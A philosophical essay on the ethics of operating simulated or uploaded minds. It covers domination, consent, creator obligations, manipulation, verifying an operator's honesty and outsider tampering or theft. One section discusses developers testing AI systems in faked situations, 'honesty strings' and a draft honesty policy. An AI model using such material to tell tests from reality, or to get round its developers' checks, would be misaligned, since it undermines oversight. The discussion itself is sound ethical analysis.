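Chomanski could reply that a perfectly just Balthasar wouldn't refuse. But Chomanski has stipulated that Balthasar will do whatever justice requires, including giving up the implant if justice requires that, so we can't use the ideal case to decide whether keeping the power is just. A better reply is that our intuitions come from a world in which people do abuse power. In a world of saints, the woman might feel about the implant as we feel about a stranger on a railway platform who could push us onto the track but obviously won't. This explains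 some of the discomfort, but we would still expect the stranger to step back if we asked.

In practice, the risk of abuse also depends on how long the power lasts. If an operator has a constant 1 per cent chance of abusing it each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one abuse is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51 per cent, over seventy years, and about 95 per cent over three hundred. A kind operator's risk may be much lower, but that operator could die, sell the company or be hacked. Even someone who cares only about expected abuse has good reason not to rely on one person's kindness for very long.

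### The kind master

In political philosophy, republicans think that unchecked power is itself a wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that you suffer domination when you are subject to another person's arbitrary power, whether or not they use it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him or gives him orders. The slave does more or less as he pleases, but only because the master lets him, and republicans think this is enough to make him unfree.

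Dependence of this kind tends to change how people behave. The slave watches his master's moods and avoids giving offence. The brother has reason to laugh at his sister's jokes and, if she can also read his thoughts, to try to find them funny. Someone who had never heard of the operator wouldn't feel this pressure, but republicans would still say that the operator dominates that person, because they object to the dependence itself and not only to its effects.

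If Chomanski is right, the sister does nothing wrong as long as we can rely on her, and her duty is to stay reliable and arrange for someone equally reliable to take over when she dies. If the republicans are right, her kindness doesn't fix the problem, and she should give up the power or submit to checks that her brother can use against her. If neither is possible yet, perhaps because no other machine can run him, it seems fairer to blame the arrangement than to blame her.

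Vrousalis takes a position in between. He thinks someone dominates another person when they take advantage of their power over that person in a disrespectful way, as part of a systematic relationship. Having the power isn't enough, since parents and lovers have it too. But the dominator needn't exercise it. A playground bully takes advantage of his strength when smaller children obey him to avoid a beating. To decide what counts as disrespectful, Vrousalis asks whether people could openly give each other their reasons without anyone having cause for shame or guilt.

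The sister passes this test if she runs her brother because she loves him. Suppose she then charges him three times what the electricity costs, because he has nowhere else to go. She probably wouldn't want to tell him the reason. On Vrousalis's account she is exploiting him, because she is using his vulnerability to enrich herself. People can exploit someone they are also protecting, so the fact that she keeps him alive doesn't change this.

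Vrousalis rejects the republican definition mainly because he has found no satisfactory account of "arbitrary" power. On his reading of Pettit, power is arbitrary when it fails to track the interests of the person under it, but it remains unclear what those interests are. And a kind master may track his slave's interests very well, in which case his power isn't arbitrary and republicans lose their best example.

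In his later work, Pettit writes of "uncontrolled" power instead. The term covers a kind master's power, because the slave has no control over him, but it also covers a lot of ordinary life. Two strong strangers on an empty street, for example, have some uncontrolled power over anyone who walks past. Republican theorists can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that the strangers have to worry about the police. An operator with no law or rival to worry about would then be near the top of the scale.

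Simulation makes both versions of the definition harder to apply. If the sister gives her brother a passion for filing and then has him do her filing, she is tracking his interests perfectly, but she also created them. A right to complain would give him little control over her if she could rewind him to before he thought of complaining. An effective check has to involve someone the operator can't edit. Pettit's tradition relies on citizens to contest decisions made in their name, but Chomanski doubts that real voters would care enough about simulated people to do it.

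The republican view seems right about powers that an operator could safely give up. An operator who keeps them owes the simulated person a better justification than the operator's own good character. Chomanski's approach is more useful when nobody can yet run a simulated person without such powers, and the only alternative to a life dependent on the operator is no life.

### Consent

Air passengers accept their vulnerability, and Chomanski argues that this is partly why we don't object to it. A simulated person can't accept or refuse before they exist. But neither can a baby, so lack of consent doesn't make creating someone wrong unless having children is also wrong, as antinatalists think it usually is. Still, the creator can't appeal to consent as an airline can, and so needs a different justification.

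Bradley and Saad argue that their invented company, OpenMind, can't defend creating the emulation Emma in the way parents can often defend having a child. Parents can often say that they wanted a child to love, and for many of them raising a child is part of a worthwhile life, but a company has no life to enrich. OpenMind creates Emma in order to use her, and it can foresee that the process will harm her over many thousands of years of experience, mostly for other people's benefit.

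A creator might try to make people who will agree afterwards to how they were made. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about minds designed to be cheerfully willing to sacrifice themselves for their makers. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that longs to dive into the sun and report what it finds. It knows that its designers gave it this wish, and it is delighted with the result. According to Bradley and Saad, the argument is that creating Sun Probe would be wrong if its mission were trivial enough, because sacrificing its life for so little would show a lack of self-respect. Steve Petersen, by contrast, argues that it is permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve us.

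Bradley and Saad don't think such examples can excuse OpenMind. Nobody knows how to give an emulation the desired values from the start, so the company has to train Emma to be willing. She can't consent to the training beforehand if the training produces her consent. She can't give informed consent either, because the process relies on deceiving her. Even if she agreed at one stage, her mind changes so much that she might not agree at the next.

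Someone who chooses to upload is in a better position. Chomanski suggests in a footnote that, if uploading preserves identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the scan. But when the alternative is death, consent is weak evidence that an arrangement is fair, because it shows only that the person prefers the terms to dying. Vrousalis imagines a passer-by who finds a man in a pit and could easily get him out, but will do so only for a million euros or a sweatshop contract. The man signs the contract. Vrousalis considers this a clear case of exploitation, even if the man ended up in the pit through his own choices, after declining cheap insurance, and even if the deal leaves him much better off. A dying woman with only one upload company to choose from is in much the same position.

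She may also change her mind. A nervous passenger has to put up with only one flight and can take the train home, but an upload who regrets her decision after forty years can leave only if the operator agrees to move or delete her. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person can't freely sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that is our reason for respecting their choices. An upload contract without a way out faces the same objection. If the operator makes copies, there is a further problem, because each copy remembers signing, though the woman who signed may have expected there to be only one of her.

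Choosing to upload can make a period of dependence on the operator acceptable, provided the person had a reasonable alternative and can still leave. It is hard to see how that choice could justify permanent control by an operator who answers to nobody.

### The obligations of a god

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from a human deserves similar moral consideration. They add that we would probably owe more to beings we had created than to human strangers, and compare these extra duties to a parent's towards a child or a god's towards a creature. They mean the comparison with a god almost literally for simulated worlds, because the manager of such a world has godlike powers over it and, in their view, a god's obligations as well.

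One reason to agree is that so much power removes the usual excuses for harm. We don't blame parents when an earthquake hurts their child, but the operator of a simulated city either caused its earthquake or could have stopped it. A historian who wanted to simulate the twentieth century with conscious inhabitants would have to justify including the wars, much as theologians have tried to explain why God allows suffering. The historian's task would be harder, because theologians can say that God's reasons are beyond human understanding, and a historian could not plausibly say the same of their own.

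The comparison combines creating someone with controlling their world, but different people may do each. A laboratory could make a mind and sell it to a hosting firm. The laboratory still brought a dependent person into existence, so the sale doesn't obviously end its duties. The firm didn't create the mind, but it can stop an earthquake in the mind's world. It seems reasonable to hold both responsible, much as a man who abandons a baby and a neighbour who takes it in and then neglects it might both be responsible.

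It is less clear what an operator with godlike power would owe the inhabitants. An operator who tried to prevent all harm would have to watch everyone and intervene constantly, and a republican would see that as worse domination than neglect. It would be better for the operator to become less necessary by telling the inhabitants where they are and gradually handing over control of their world. Good parents do something similar over about eighteen years, but a simulated person may never be able to take over the hardware. In that case, the operator's duty to keep them running continues after they grow up.

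In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that any conscious being has moral status, so conscious simulated people matter as we do, even if they can't feel pleasure or pain. He imagines an extreme version of the Vulcans from *Star Trek*, who think and perceive but never enjoy or suffer anything, and finds it obvious that killing them would be wrong. If he is right, an operator couldn't justify shutting down a populated simulation by first removing everyone's capacity to suffer. Permanently ending a simulation with a million conscious inhabitants would be comparable to killing a million people, and starting one would require at least as much thought as having a child.

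Creators sometimes have a reason to destroy the minds they created. OpenMind might claim self-defence, since an emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the Emmas it destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company knowingly created whatever danger the others posed. Death might also deprive Emma of more than it deprives a human, if her hardware would have let her live indefinitely. Saving backups only partly helps, because someone has to make sure nobody ever deletes them. But storage is much cheaper than computation, so an operator who runs out of money can usually pause people instead of deleting them, and hope somebody else will pay to restart them.

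OpenMind might also say that Emma has a life worth living and wouldn't exist if the company had been forbidden to do these things to her. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from Schwitzgebel. You wrong a colleague by punching her in the nose, even if you helped her get a pay rise that did her more good than the punch did harm. The benefits may also go to the wrong person, since a pleasant life for the final version of Emma does nothing for the versions the company deleted on the way. Balthasar likewise can't justify using the implant by pointing out that the child owes him her life.

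### Is a manipulated person responsible for what they do?

An operator with enough power could decide what a person wants and believes. Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, argues that a person controlled in this way would very likely still be responsible for their actions.

The argument is a response to the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who tells four stories in which a man named Plum kills a man named White. In one story, scientists control Plum's brain directly. In another, they programmed him in advance to reason in a way that would lead to the killing. In a third, his family and community trained him rigorously to be that way. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. Many people excuse the Plum whom the scientists control. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any of the stories, and concludes that in a deterministic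 universe nobody is responsible for anything. Some of his opponents accept that the stories are alike and conclude that Plum is responsible in all of them. Each side starts from an intuition that the other doesn't share. Wen hopes to break the deadlock with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If we live in a simulation, someone is manipulating us.
2. Even if we live in a simulation, we are morally responsible.
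3. We live in a simulation.
4. Therefore, people can be manipulated and still be morally responsible.

Wen defends the first premise by arguing that simulation and manipulation share a structure. In both, someone sets the starting conditions, fixed laws govern what follows, and a person ends up acting through what looks like their own normal psychology.

Two arguments support the second premise. One is that the makers of a simulation have a reason to let its inhabitants be responsible, because responsibility helps make life meaningful, and people with meaningful lives are more motivated to do what the makers want. The other starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that responsibility is closely tied to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People in a simulated society can act, form relationships, and resent or admire each other, so they have the social setting in which we normally hold one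 another responsible.

The third premise has the least support, since Wen assumes it without argument. But the conclusion is only that people can be both manipulated and responsible. To show that, Wen needs just one possible simulation whose inhabitants are both, and it doesn't have to be ours. The third premise is therefore easy to replace, and the argument really depends on the second.

Neither defence of it is convincing. Makers who want motivated inhabitants need them only to believe they are responsible, and that belief could be false. The social conditions don't establish responsibility either, because Plum's world also contains people, actions and resentment, yet it is still a puzzle whether he is responsible when scientists control his brain. Wen acknowledges that these conditions strongly indicate responsibility but don't guarantee it, and that the argument probably won't persuade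 readers who already sympathise with Pereboom.

The first premise also fails to distinguish having power from using it. Wen notes that a simulator could rewrite anyone's mind with a few lines of code, which is more power than the scientists have over Plum, but might choose not to. If the simulator sets up a world with no plan for anyone in it and then leaves it alone, a murderer in that world has the same reasons as a murderer elsewhere, and the same ability to act on them or resist them. It would be strange to excuse him because of something the simulator could have done to him but didn't. Chalmers similarly says that we can have free will in virtual worlds if we have it in the physical world.

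The case is different when the operator uses the power. For example, the bank's former head of security gives up the password after hundreds of rewound attempts. By Wen's argument, she may well be responsible for giving it away, since she acts for a reason that seems good to her. But it would be harsh to blame her much, because many people would fail if someone could test them that thoroughly. Even if she is fully responsible, that doesn't excuse the operator, just as a victim's being of sound mind when she signed doesn't excuse a swindler.

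## What a simulated person can learn about the operator

Whether an operator's power does harm depends largely on the operator, so a simulated person has good reason to find out what the operator is like. In the earlier example, a sister runs her brother's emulation. Suppose she can no longer afford the machine and moves him to a hosting firm, which runs him in return for doing its accounts. She promises to write every Sunday, and each week a letter arrives in her style. The letters may be hers, or the firm may have stopped forwarding her letters months ago, perhaps because she kept asking him to leave, and started writing cheerful ones in her name.

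All the brother's evidence passes through the firm's computers. Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, argues that nobody can prove they are outside a simulation, because a simulation could supply any evidence of ordinary reality, including the behaviour of other people. Someone inside a simulation could get proof of that, since the simulators could reveal themselves and show how it works. The brother already knows that he is in a simulation, but he has a similar problem in judging the firm's honesty, since he might catch it in a lie but no letter could prove that it never lies.

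Evidence can still make honesty more or less likely. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that the firm is honest after a test = odds before × P(result | honest) / P(result | deceiving).

Suppose he starts out thinking the firm is as likely to be honest as deceiving, and asks his sister something that only the two of them know. She is a little forgetful, so if the firm is honest, he gets the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If the firm is deceiving him and has to guess, he gets it 5 per cent of the time. A right answer then raises the chance that the firm is honest to 95 per cent. But a deceiving firm that could look up the answer in his memory would do as well as an honest one, so he would learn nothing. If he thinks half of all deceiving firms could do that, a right answer raises the chance that the firm is honest to only about 66 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to about 9 per cent.

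### Looking for glitches

Simulating everything in full detail takes a lot of computing power, so an operator will probably take shortcuts. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* give the example of a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is watching. A simple model that gives the water's temperature a day later may be enough. If someone watches the ice melt, the model needs more detail, and if they record images for scientific analysis, it needs far more. Simplifying a hurricane would be risky because it leaves many traces on other things, and someone could later analyse them and notice the shortcut.

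The brother would do better to check places where the firm claims to show him the physical world than to film the rain on his window and measure the drops. The drops would show him only that the firm simulates rain in limited detail. If the firm offers a live view of his old street, he can compare the shadows with the date and the buses with the timetable. To fool him, a fabricated street would have to agree with everything else the firm has told him about the town.

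A firm that can read his mind will know which shadow he is about to measure and can render it correctly. If it reacts too late, it can rewind him, or edit him so that he loses interest in shadows. Without those powers, the firm would have to keep the whole street consistent for years without knowing what he will check, and he would have a fair chance of catching a mistake. Similarly, according to the appendices, simulators who control what people observe, and when, can use much simpler models.

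A glitch is better evidence of carelessness than of malice, since honest firms have bugs too. The appendices report Julian Togelius's suggestion that quantum mechanics might be a sign of simulation. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, reality becomes definite only when someone is conscious of it, as one would expect if a simulator computed only what people observe. If Togelius were right, we would have learned something about our simulator's computing resources but nothing about their intentions.

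### A secret agreed before the scan

Before the scan, the brother and sister could have agreed on a secret word for her to put in her first letter. This would protect him from anyone who controls his post but can't read his memory, such as an outsider who intercepts the letters. It would fail against a firm that can read his memory, because the scan copied the word too.

The firm can find the word without understanding how his brain stores it. It can send him a letter containing a guess, watch whether he relaxes, and rewind him if he doesn't. If the word is one of 10,000 common ones, the firm needs about 5,000 guesses on average. At ten seconds each, that takes about 14 hours, or much less if the firm runs several copies of him at once. A long random phrase would be too hard to guess, but the firm could still show one copy a convincing imitation of his sister, who says she has forgotten the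 phrase and asks him to remind her.

Cryptography can partly solve this. A one-way function easily turns a secret into a number, but working out the secret from the number is practically impossible. The sister could keep the secret to herself and have her brother memorise only the number. Reading his mind then wouldn't reveal the secret, and when she sent it in a letter, he could check it by doing the calculation. But he would probably use a calculator that the firm supplies, and the firm can program it to approve anything. Once the secret has arrived, the firm can also copy it into forged letters and show them to a version of him from before the real letter came.

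### A signed letter from a friend

A digital signature avoids the need for a shared secret. The sister signs each letter with a private key, a number only she knows, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the letter is hers and that nobody has changed it. If the brother really can do the check himself, the firm can't forge her letters, only withhold them. A missing letter would then be a warning. The firm could postpone the warning by pausing him before Sunday, but he would do no bookkeeping while paused.

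Suppose a simulated man uses his sister's public key to check that her signed letters are genuine. If the firm running him can interfere with the check, it can replace the key on his virtual computer with its own. If he has memorised the key, the firm can change what he remembers. It can also reuse genuine letters by rewinding him. To make sure that a letter is recent, he might send his sister a random number and ask her to include it. The firm could forward the number in March, keep her signed reply, and in September restore him to the moment before he chose the number. If the program is deterministic and his surroundings are the same, he will choose the same number again and accept the March letter as new.

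Even a recent and genuine letter shows him only what his sister believes. She may have visited the firm and spoken to a contented copy of him while other copies were working nights. Her letter would be more useful if she could check for herself what the computer was running. Some chips can already sign statements about this.

### A puzzle the operator can't solve

The brother could also ask for something the firm couldn't produce. Before the scan, his sister picks two prime numbers of about 309 digits each, multiplies them and has him memorise the 617-digit product. No known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes in a reasonable time. If a letter contains them, whoever wrote it almost certainly got them from her. He can check them without a calculator, because long multiplication takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, or a little over a day at one per second.

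Working by hand avoids the rigged calculator, but the firm also supplies the pencil and paper and could alter a digit while he looks away. It could also get the sister to solve the puzzle, then send him her primes in a letter it has otherwise rewritten. Someone who can't play chess can use the same trick to hold their own against two grandmasters by post, relaying each one's moves to the other. A signature that covers the whole letter would prevent this. A time limit doesn't help, because the firm can pause him until it has an answer.

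An operator who can edit the brother's mind can defeat all of these tests by making him feel that he has done the check and that it came out right. In a thought experiment in his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes wondered whether God might make him go wrong whenever he added two and three. An operator could, in principle, write software that does this to a simulated person.

Still, the brother's doubts are weak evidence that the firm can't easily edit him. An operator who wanted him free of suspicion, and could edit him as OpenMind edited Emma, would already have removed them. The evidence is weak because the firm may be able to edit him but consider his suspicions harmless.

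### Are beliefs inside a simulation true?

Chalmers has an answer to part of Descartes's worry. Simulation realism, as he calls it, is the view that objects in a simulation are real and that most beliefs people form about them in a perfect, lifelong simulation are true. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, argues for it first with the example of light:

1. Photons are whatever play the photon role, that is, whatever does the things physics says photons do.
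2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

The same goes for tables and trees. On this view, our ordinary claims about the world are true mainly because of its causal structure, and a good simulation has roughly the same structure as the world it simulates. Someone who discovered they had always lived in a simulation would learn what tables are made of, but wouldn't have to conclude that there are no tables. In a passage that The Philosopher quotes, Chalmers extends this view to Descartes's evil demon, so the view doesn't require a friendly operator.

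Terence Horgan disagrees, as Chalmers reports in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. Horgan argues that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, such as shape and distance. A brain in a vat has the same experiences as we do, so it attributes the same properties to the things around it. But those things are patterns in a computer, which don't have those properties, so its beliefs are mostly false.

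Chalmers replies by comparing space with colour. An apple looks as if its surface has a simple, primitive redness. Physicists have found no such quality, but we still call apples red because we now use the word for whatever physical property makes them look that way. We also experience space as an absolute container that obeys Euclid's geometry. According to relativity, there is no such thing, but Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If the absence of primitive space doesn't make that false in the physical world, it is hard to see why it would in a simulation.

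Horgan accepts this treatment of colour but not of space. He thinks there are limits on what our spatial words could refer to, and that these exclude digital properties. Chalmers finds the limits unclear and poorly supported. Chalmers seems right that physics has already forced us to give up the idea that space is as it appears. But Horgan could accept that and still think an arrangement of data is too unlike a distance to count as one. Neither has a rule for deciding how similar the two must be.

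The brother is a harder case for realism than someone who has always lived in a simulation. He learned the word "oak" from physical oaks. On his first morning as an upload, he looks out of the window and thinks he sees an oak. He is probably wrong, but after he has spent forty years discussing virtual oaks with his neighbours, the word may cover them too. Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* quotes a passage in which Chalmers imagines this kind of trick, with simulators moving someone from an ordinary life into a temporary duplicate. In his précis, Chalmers claims only limited success against doubts about temporary and local simulations.

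If realism is completely right, even for the brother, then the desk and the letter on it are real, but his sister still didn't write the letter. The structure of the virtual world determines whether there is a letter on the desk, but who wrote it and why depends on what happened outside that world. Whether he is right to believe that nobody has rewound him and that the firm will keep its promises also depends on what happens outside. The appendices include a similar concession about science, that a simulation could mislead its inhabitants about particular matters, such as how much computing power is available, without making most of their beliefs false.

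Realism also doesn't show whether the people around him have minds. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators may prefer to build worlds with only one conscious inhabitant, because they would need fewer resources or because fewer people could suffer in them. Chalmers agrees that life in such a world would be very bad, and that the structure of the physical world can't establish that other people are conscious. But he points out that most conscious beings could live in crowded worlds even if solitary ones are more common. Given a million simulations with one conscious person each and a single simulation with a billion, a conscious being picked at random is a thousand times as likely to live in the crowded one. That is some comfort to a person who knows nothing about their operator, but much less to someone whose operator would profit from replacing his friends with chatbots.

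How much the brother should trust a letter also depends on how many such letters are fake. Some philosophers hold that seeing a real thing gives better evidence than seeing a perfect imitation, even if the viewer can't tell the difference. Chalmers replies that if you know nine out of ten apparent zebras in a zoo are holograms, you should be 90 per cent confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it is real. By the same reasoning, if the brother knows that firms like his forge nine letters in ten, he should doubt even the genuine ones, so an operator that often lies makes it hard for anyone in its care to believe the truth.

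### Goodwill and self-interest

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier described trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible ill will, or lack of goodwill, without expecting either. She distinguished this from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Russell Hardin's account in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) did not require goodwill. He held that I trust you if I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue.

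Hardin's example comes from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel in charge of army money lends it to a merchant, Trifonov, after each audit, and Trifonov always returns it with a profit before the next one. When the colonel is about to lose his post and asks for the last loan back, Trifonov says he never received any money. His character need not have changed, since he can expect no more business from the colonel, and the colonel can't complain without exposing himself.

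Baier's account fits the brother's trust in his sister. When she ran the machine, he depended on her affection, so he needed to know about her character. If she had deceived him, he would have felt betrayed even if it did him no harm. Hardin's account fits the firm, which he has no reason to think is fond of him. He can trust it, in Hardin's sense, for as long as it earns more by treating him well than by treating him badly, and he should expect it to behave like Trifonov when that stops. He therefore needs to know about the firm's business.

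A mind created inside a simulation may depend completely on an operator it has never heard of. It might trust its surroundings without ever deciding to, as Baier thought infants trust their parents. Once it learned about the operator, it would have to decide whether to trust someone it didn't know.

Operators could also create trust by editing a simulated person's mind, so a feeling of trust is poor evidence that the operator deserves it. Baier proposed judging the moral quality of a trust relationship by whether the trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A firm that relies on a simulated person not knowing about the edits would fail this test, because telling him about them would undermine his trust.

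### Grounds for trust

The brother's best evidence about his sister is probably what he knew of her before he was uploaded. He remembers thirty years of her behaviour, including times when she could have cheated him and didn't. The firm would find it very hard to invent all that without contradicting his other memories. But for most of those years he could have left or retaliated, so her kindness then doesn't show how she would behave with complete power over him. His memories of her also give him no evidence about the firm's staff.

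A simulated person can learn something about an unfamiliar operator from its reputation, provided that the news reaches him and that victims can complain. He could read the reviews before the scan, but afterwards the firm can choose which ones he sees. Someone whom the firm has rewound to a point before it mistreated them won't remember anything to complain about. If a firm has ten thousand happy customers and no complaints, it may be treating them well or erasing their memories of mistreatment. Reports from inspectors and former employees are better evidence, because the firm can't edit those people's memories.

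Repeated dealings give the firm a reason to be honest only if it would lose something by being caught. Let *g* be what the firm gains from a deception, *d* the chance that the brother finds out, and *L* the value of the future work it would then lose. Deceiving him pays if

*g* > *d* × *L*.

If a simulated person's future work is worth £100,000 to the firm that runs him, and the firm would lose it if he discovered a deception, then an even chance of discovery means the deception must bring in more than £50,000 to be profitable. If the firm can cut that chance to 1 per cent by rewinding him to an earlier state, the deception only has to bring in more than £1,000. A long and friendly history is therefore weak evidence of the firm's honesty when it can erase his memory of that history. The evidence is stronger if his sister keeps her own record of what the firm has promised him.

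The firm's need for the simulated bookkeeper's cooperation is a better basis for inference, because it limits how much the firm can lie. The firm can lie to him about the weather or his sister, but it has to show him real invoices to get correct accounts. He may also learn from those accounts how much the firm depends on bookkeepers like him. An operator who only wants to see how he behaves can invent everything, and the bookkeeper may be unable to tell whether he is doing a real job or being tested.

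### Promises that an operator can make believable

An honest operator has the opposite problem, because it may be unable to convince a simulated person that it is telling the truth. Lukas Finnveden discusses this problem for AI systems in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025). Developers control what these systems remember and perceive, and routinely test them in made-up situations, so a system could reasonably suspect that a real offer is another test. Finnveden proposes that developers never fake the situations in which they might want to make a genuine deal. They could also choose a string of text, the "honesty string", and never lie when it is present. Finally, he proposes compensating systems that lose out by helping people, especially those systems that were deceived.

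Finnveden considers using a cryptographic key instead of the honesty string, but knows of no way for a language model to verify one without external tools, which somebody could tamper with. He is more hopeful about public promises and a record of keeping them. Future systems might learn about both from so many ordinary documents that forging them all would be hard. He admits that a determined deceiver could let a system browse the internet and pause it before each page to fabricate what it sees next. He also asks whether it is acceptable for developers to try huge numbers of phrasings until a system agrees to a deal, much as an operator might with rewound copies of a person. He disapproves if this works by creating false beliefs.

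Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated staff could use the honesty markers. The company would log every authorised use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The company would also protect employees who revealed violations, and keep the data it needed to compensate systems later. One exception would let the company put lies between the markers in some safety tests if it had trained the system to expect this.

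A hosting firm could adopt similar rules for uploads. A dishonest firm could still use the honesty marker to lie and show the brother a forged log, but the rules would help an honest firm, because outsiders could hold it to its word and he might have heard of its record before his scan. How much that should reassure him depends on the stakes. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Being honest with AIs*, one reader said they couldn't lend a million dollars purely on good faith, and that when the stakes are high enough you need an enforceable contract.

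## Why outsiders would tamper with the environment

An outsider may deceive a simulated person even if the operator is honest. For example, even if the firm hosting the simulated bookkeeper forwards all his sister's letters unaltered, a competitor of one of the firm's clients could break into its computers, or pay a technician, to change the invoices the bookkeeper works from. Whether the competitor does so will depend on what it would gain from false accounts and what it stands to lose.

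### When tampering pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as an ordinary choice between costs and benefits, and the same approach works here. Let *s* be the chance that tampering succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *C* the cost of trying, *r* the chance that an outside authority catches the outsider, and *L* the penalty. On average, tampering pays if

*sG* > *C* + *rL*.

Suppose the gain is 100, the chance of success is 20 per cent, the attempt costs 5, and the chance of being caught is 30 per cent. The expected gain is 20, and the expected cost is 5 plus 30 per cent of the penalty, so tampering is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 50. The expected cost is 14 with a penalty of 30 and 23 with a penalty of 60.

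The authority has to be external because the victim usually can't punish anybody and the operator may have taken a bribe. Its chance of catching someone is often low because somebody must notice the tampering, investigators must trace it, and a court must act. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, *r* is only 12.5 per cent, and the penalty has to exceed 120. A thief who copies a person without changing anything may leave nothing for the victim to notice, so *r* could be close to zero. A foreign intelligence service may disregard *r* because no court can reach it.

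An outsider who has stolen a copy can practise on it, just as an operator can. If each of ten forgeries has an independent 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 89 per cent. If practising raises the cost from 5 to 15, the penalty needed to deter the outsider rises from 50 to almost 250. This assumes that the original will react as the copy did, so the outsider needs to know what the original has seen and heard since the theft.

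### Stealing a skilled worker

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses standard economics to forecast a society in which brain emulations do most of the work. He expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, because a thief could torture or enslave them, expose their secrets, or profit from the investment in their skills. Because training costs much more than copying, he forecasts that employers will train one copy and then duplicate it. Someone who steals a trained surgeon would get the benefit of fifteen years of education without paying for it.

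The thief still has to get her to work. The easiest way may be to forge her usual hospital, including its staff and a full list of patients, so that she never learns of the theft. Stealing a mind therefore tends to involve tampering with its environment.

Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but mostly unprofitable. Once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of renting the hardware. If a worker's hour sells for £12 and her computer costs £10 an hour, a slave owner makes only £2 an hour. Some emulations would also let anyone copy and run them, so there would be less reason to steal a similar worker.

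But theft would be much more profitable in the early years, when few people have been scanned and skills are scarce, because wages would be much higher. In the example, the thief also pays for computing. A thief who stole that too would make a profit of £12 an hour instead of £2. Low wages also don't deter someone who wants a victim to torture.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, and expect it to be more destabilising for world politics if processor time is easy to steal. They tentatively lean towards the view that defenders can keep the computers secure. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors should also discourage thieves, since a gang that needs a warehouse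 full of machines to run one emulated surgeon has high costs and is fairly easy to find.

### Holding a copy to ransom

A kidnapper can threaten to hurt a copy unless someone outside pays, drops a lawsuit or unlocks a door. The person under pressure may be a husband, a business partner or the woman whose mind the kidnapper copied, if she is still alive or running elsewhere. She would know how the copy would feel.

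Paying a ransom might bring home a biological hostage, but a family that pays for an uploaded one can't check that the kidnapper has deleted or handed over every copy. Companies face the same problem when criminals steal their files and demand money not to publish them. If a family would pay £100,000 for certain release but thinks only one kidnapper in five keeps the bargain, the deal is worth at most £20,000 to them. A reputation for keeping bargains would help a kidnapper, but it's hard to earn one when nobody can verify a deletion.

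The kidnapper can also apply pressure that the kidnapper of a biological person cannot. If the copy runs at a thousand times normal speed, it experiences about five and a half years of captivity while its family takes a weekend to decide. The kidnapper can also make several copies suffer at once, and can make new demands next year with another copy.

An outsider may demand a ransom for a copy of an uploaded person without having one. Fraudsters already telephone people in the imitated voice of a relative and ask for ransom money. A chatbot that imitates an uploaded woman's voice and style would only have to beg for a few minutes, and her family would be under pressure and have little time to test it. The outsider would avoid the cost of a break-in, though families will pay less once they know how common the trick is.

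### Extracting secrets

An operator could question the bank's former head of security hundreds of times by rewinding her, and an outsider with a stolen copy could do the same. The outsider has a further advantage if the bank doesn't know about the theft, because the bank then has no reason to change the password. To get it, the outsider might wake the copy in a simulation of her old office, where a new colleague has locked himself out of the system and the manager is on holiday.

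The bank can easily protect itself by changing its passwords every week, so that an old copy won't know the current ones. But a lawyer can't change what a client confessed, and a police officer can't easily move every witness in hiding. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, or at least 192 in a sixteen-hour day. Each copy protects the person against deletion, but if the person knows lasting secrets, it also gives a thief another chance to steal them.

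### Changing testimony, advice or a vote

An outsider who wants to change a court case has to deceive the witness the court recognises, because the court won't listen to a stolen copy of her. The outsider also has to leave her in place, still trusted by everyone. If anyone discovers the tampering before the verdict, her testimony is worthless.

A small change to the environment is often enough. Suppose a pension fund relies on a simulated adviser, and an outsider wants the fund to buy a worthless mine. The outsider only has to alter one geologist's report among the hundreds the adviser reads that month. She would reason from it as carefully as ever, her signature on the advice would be genuine, and engineers who searched her mind for edits would find none.

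Memory can be altered the same way. Since the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has shown in experiments that misleading questions and information can change what people remember of an event. An outsider who controls a witness's newspaper for the month before a trial could exploit this effect without knowing how her brain stores memories.

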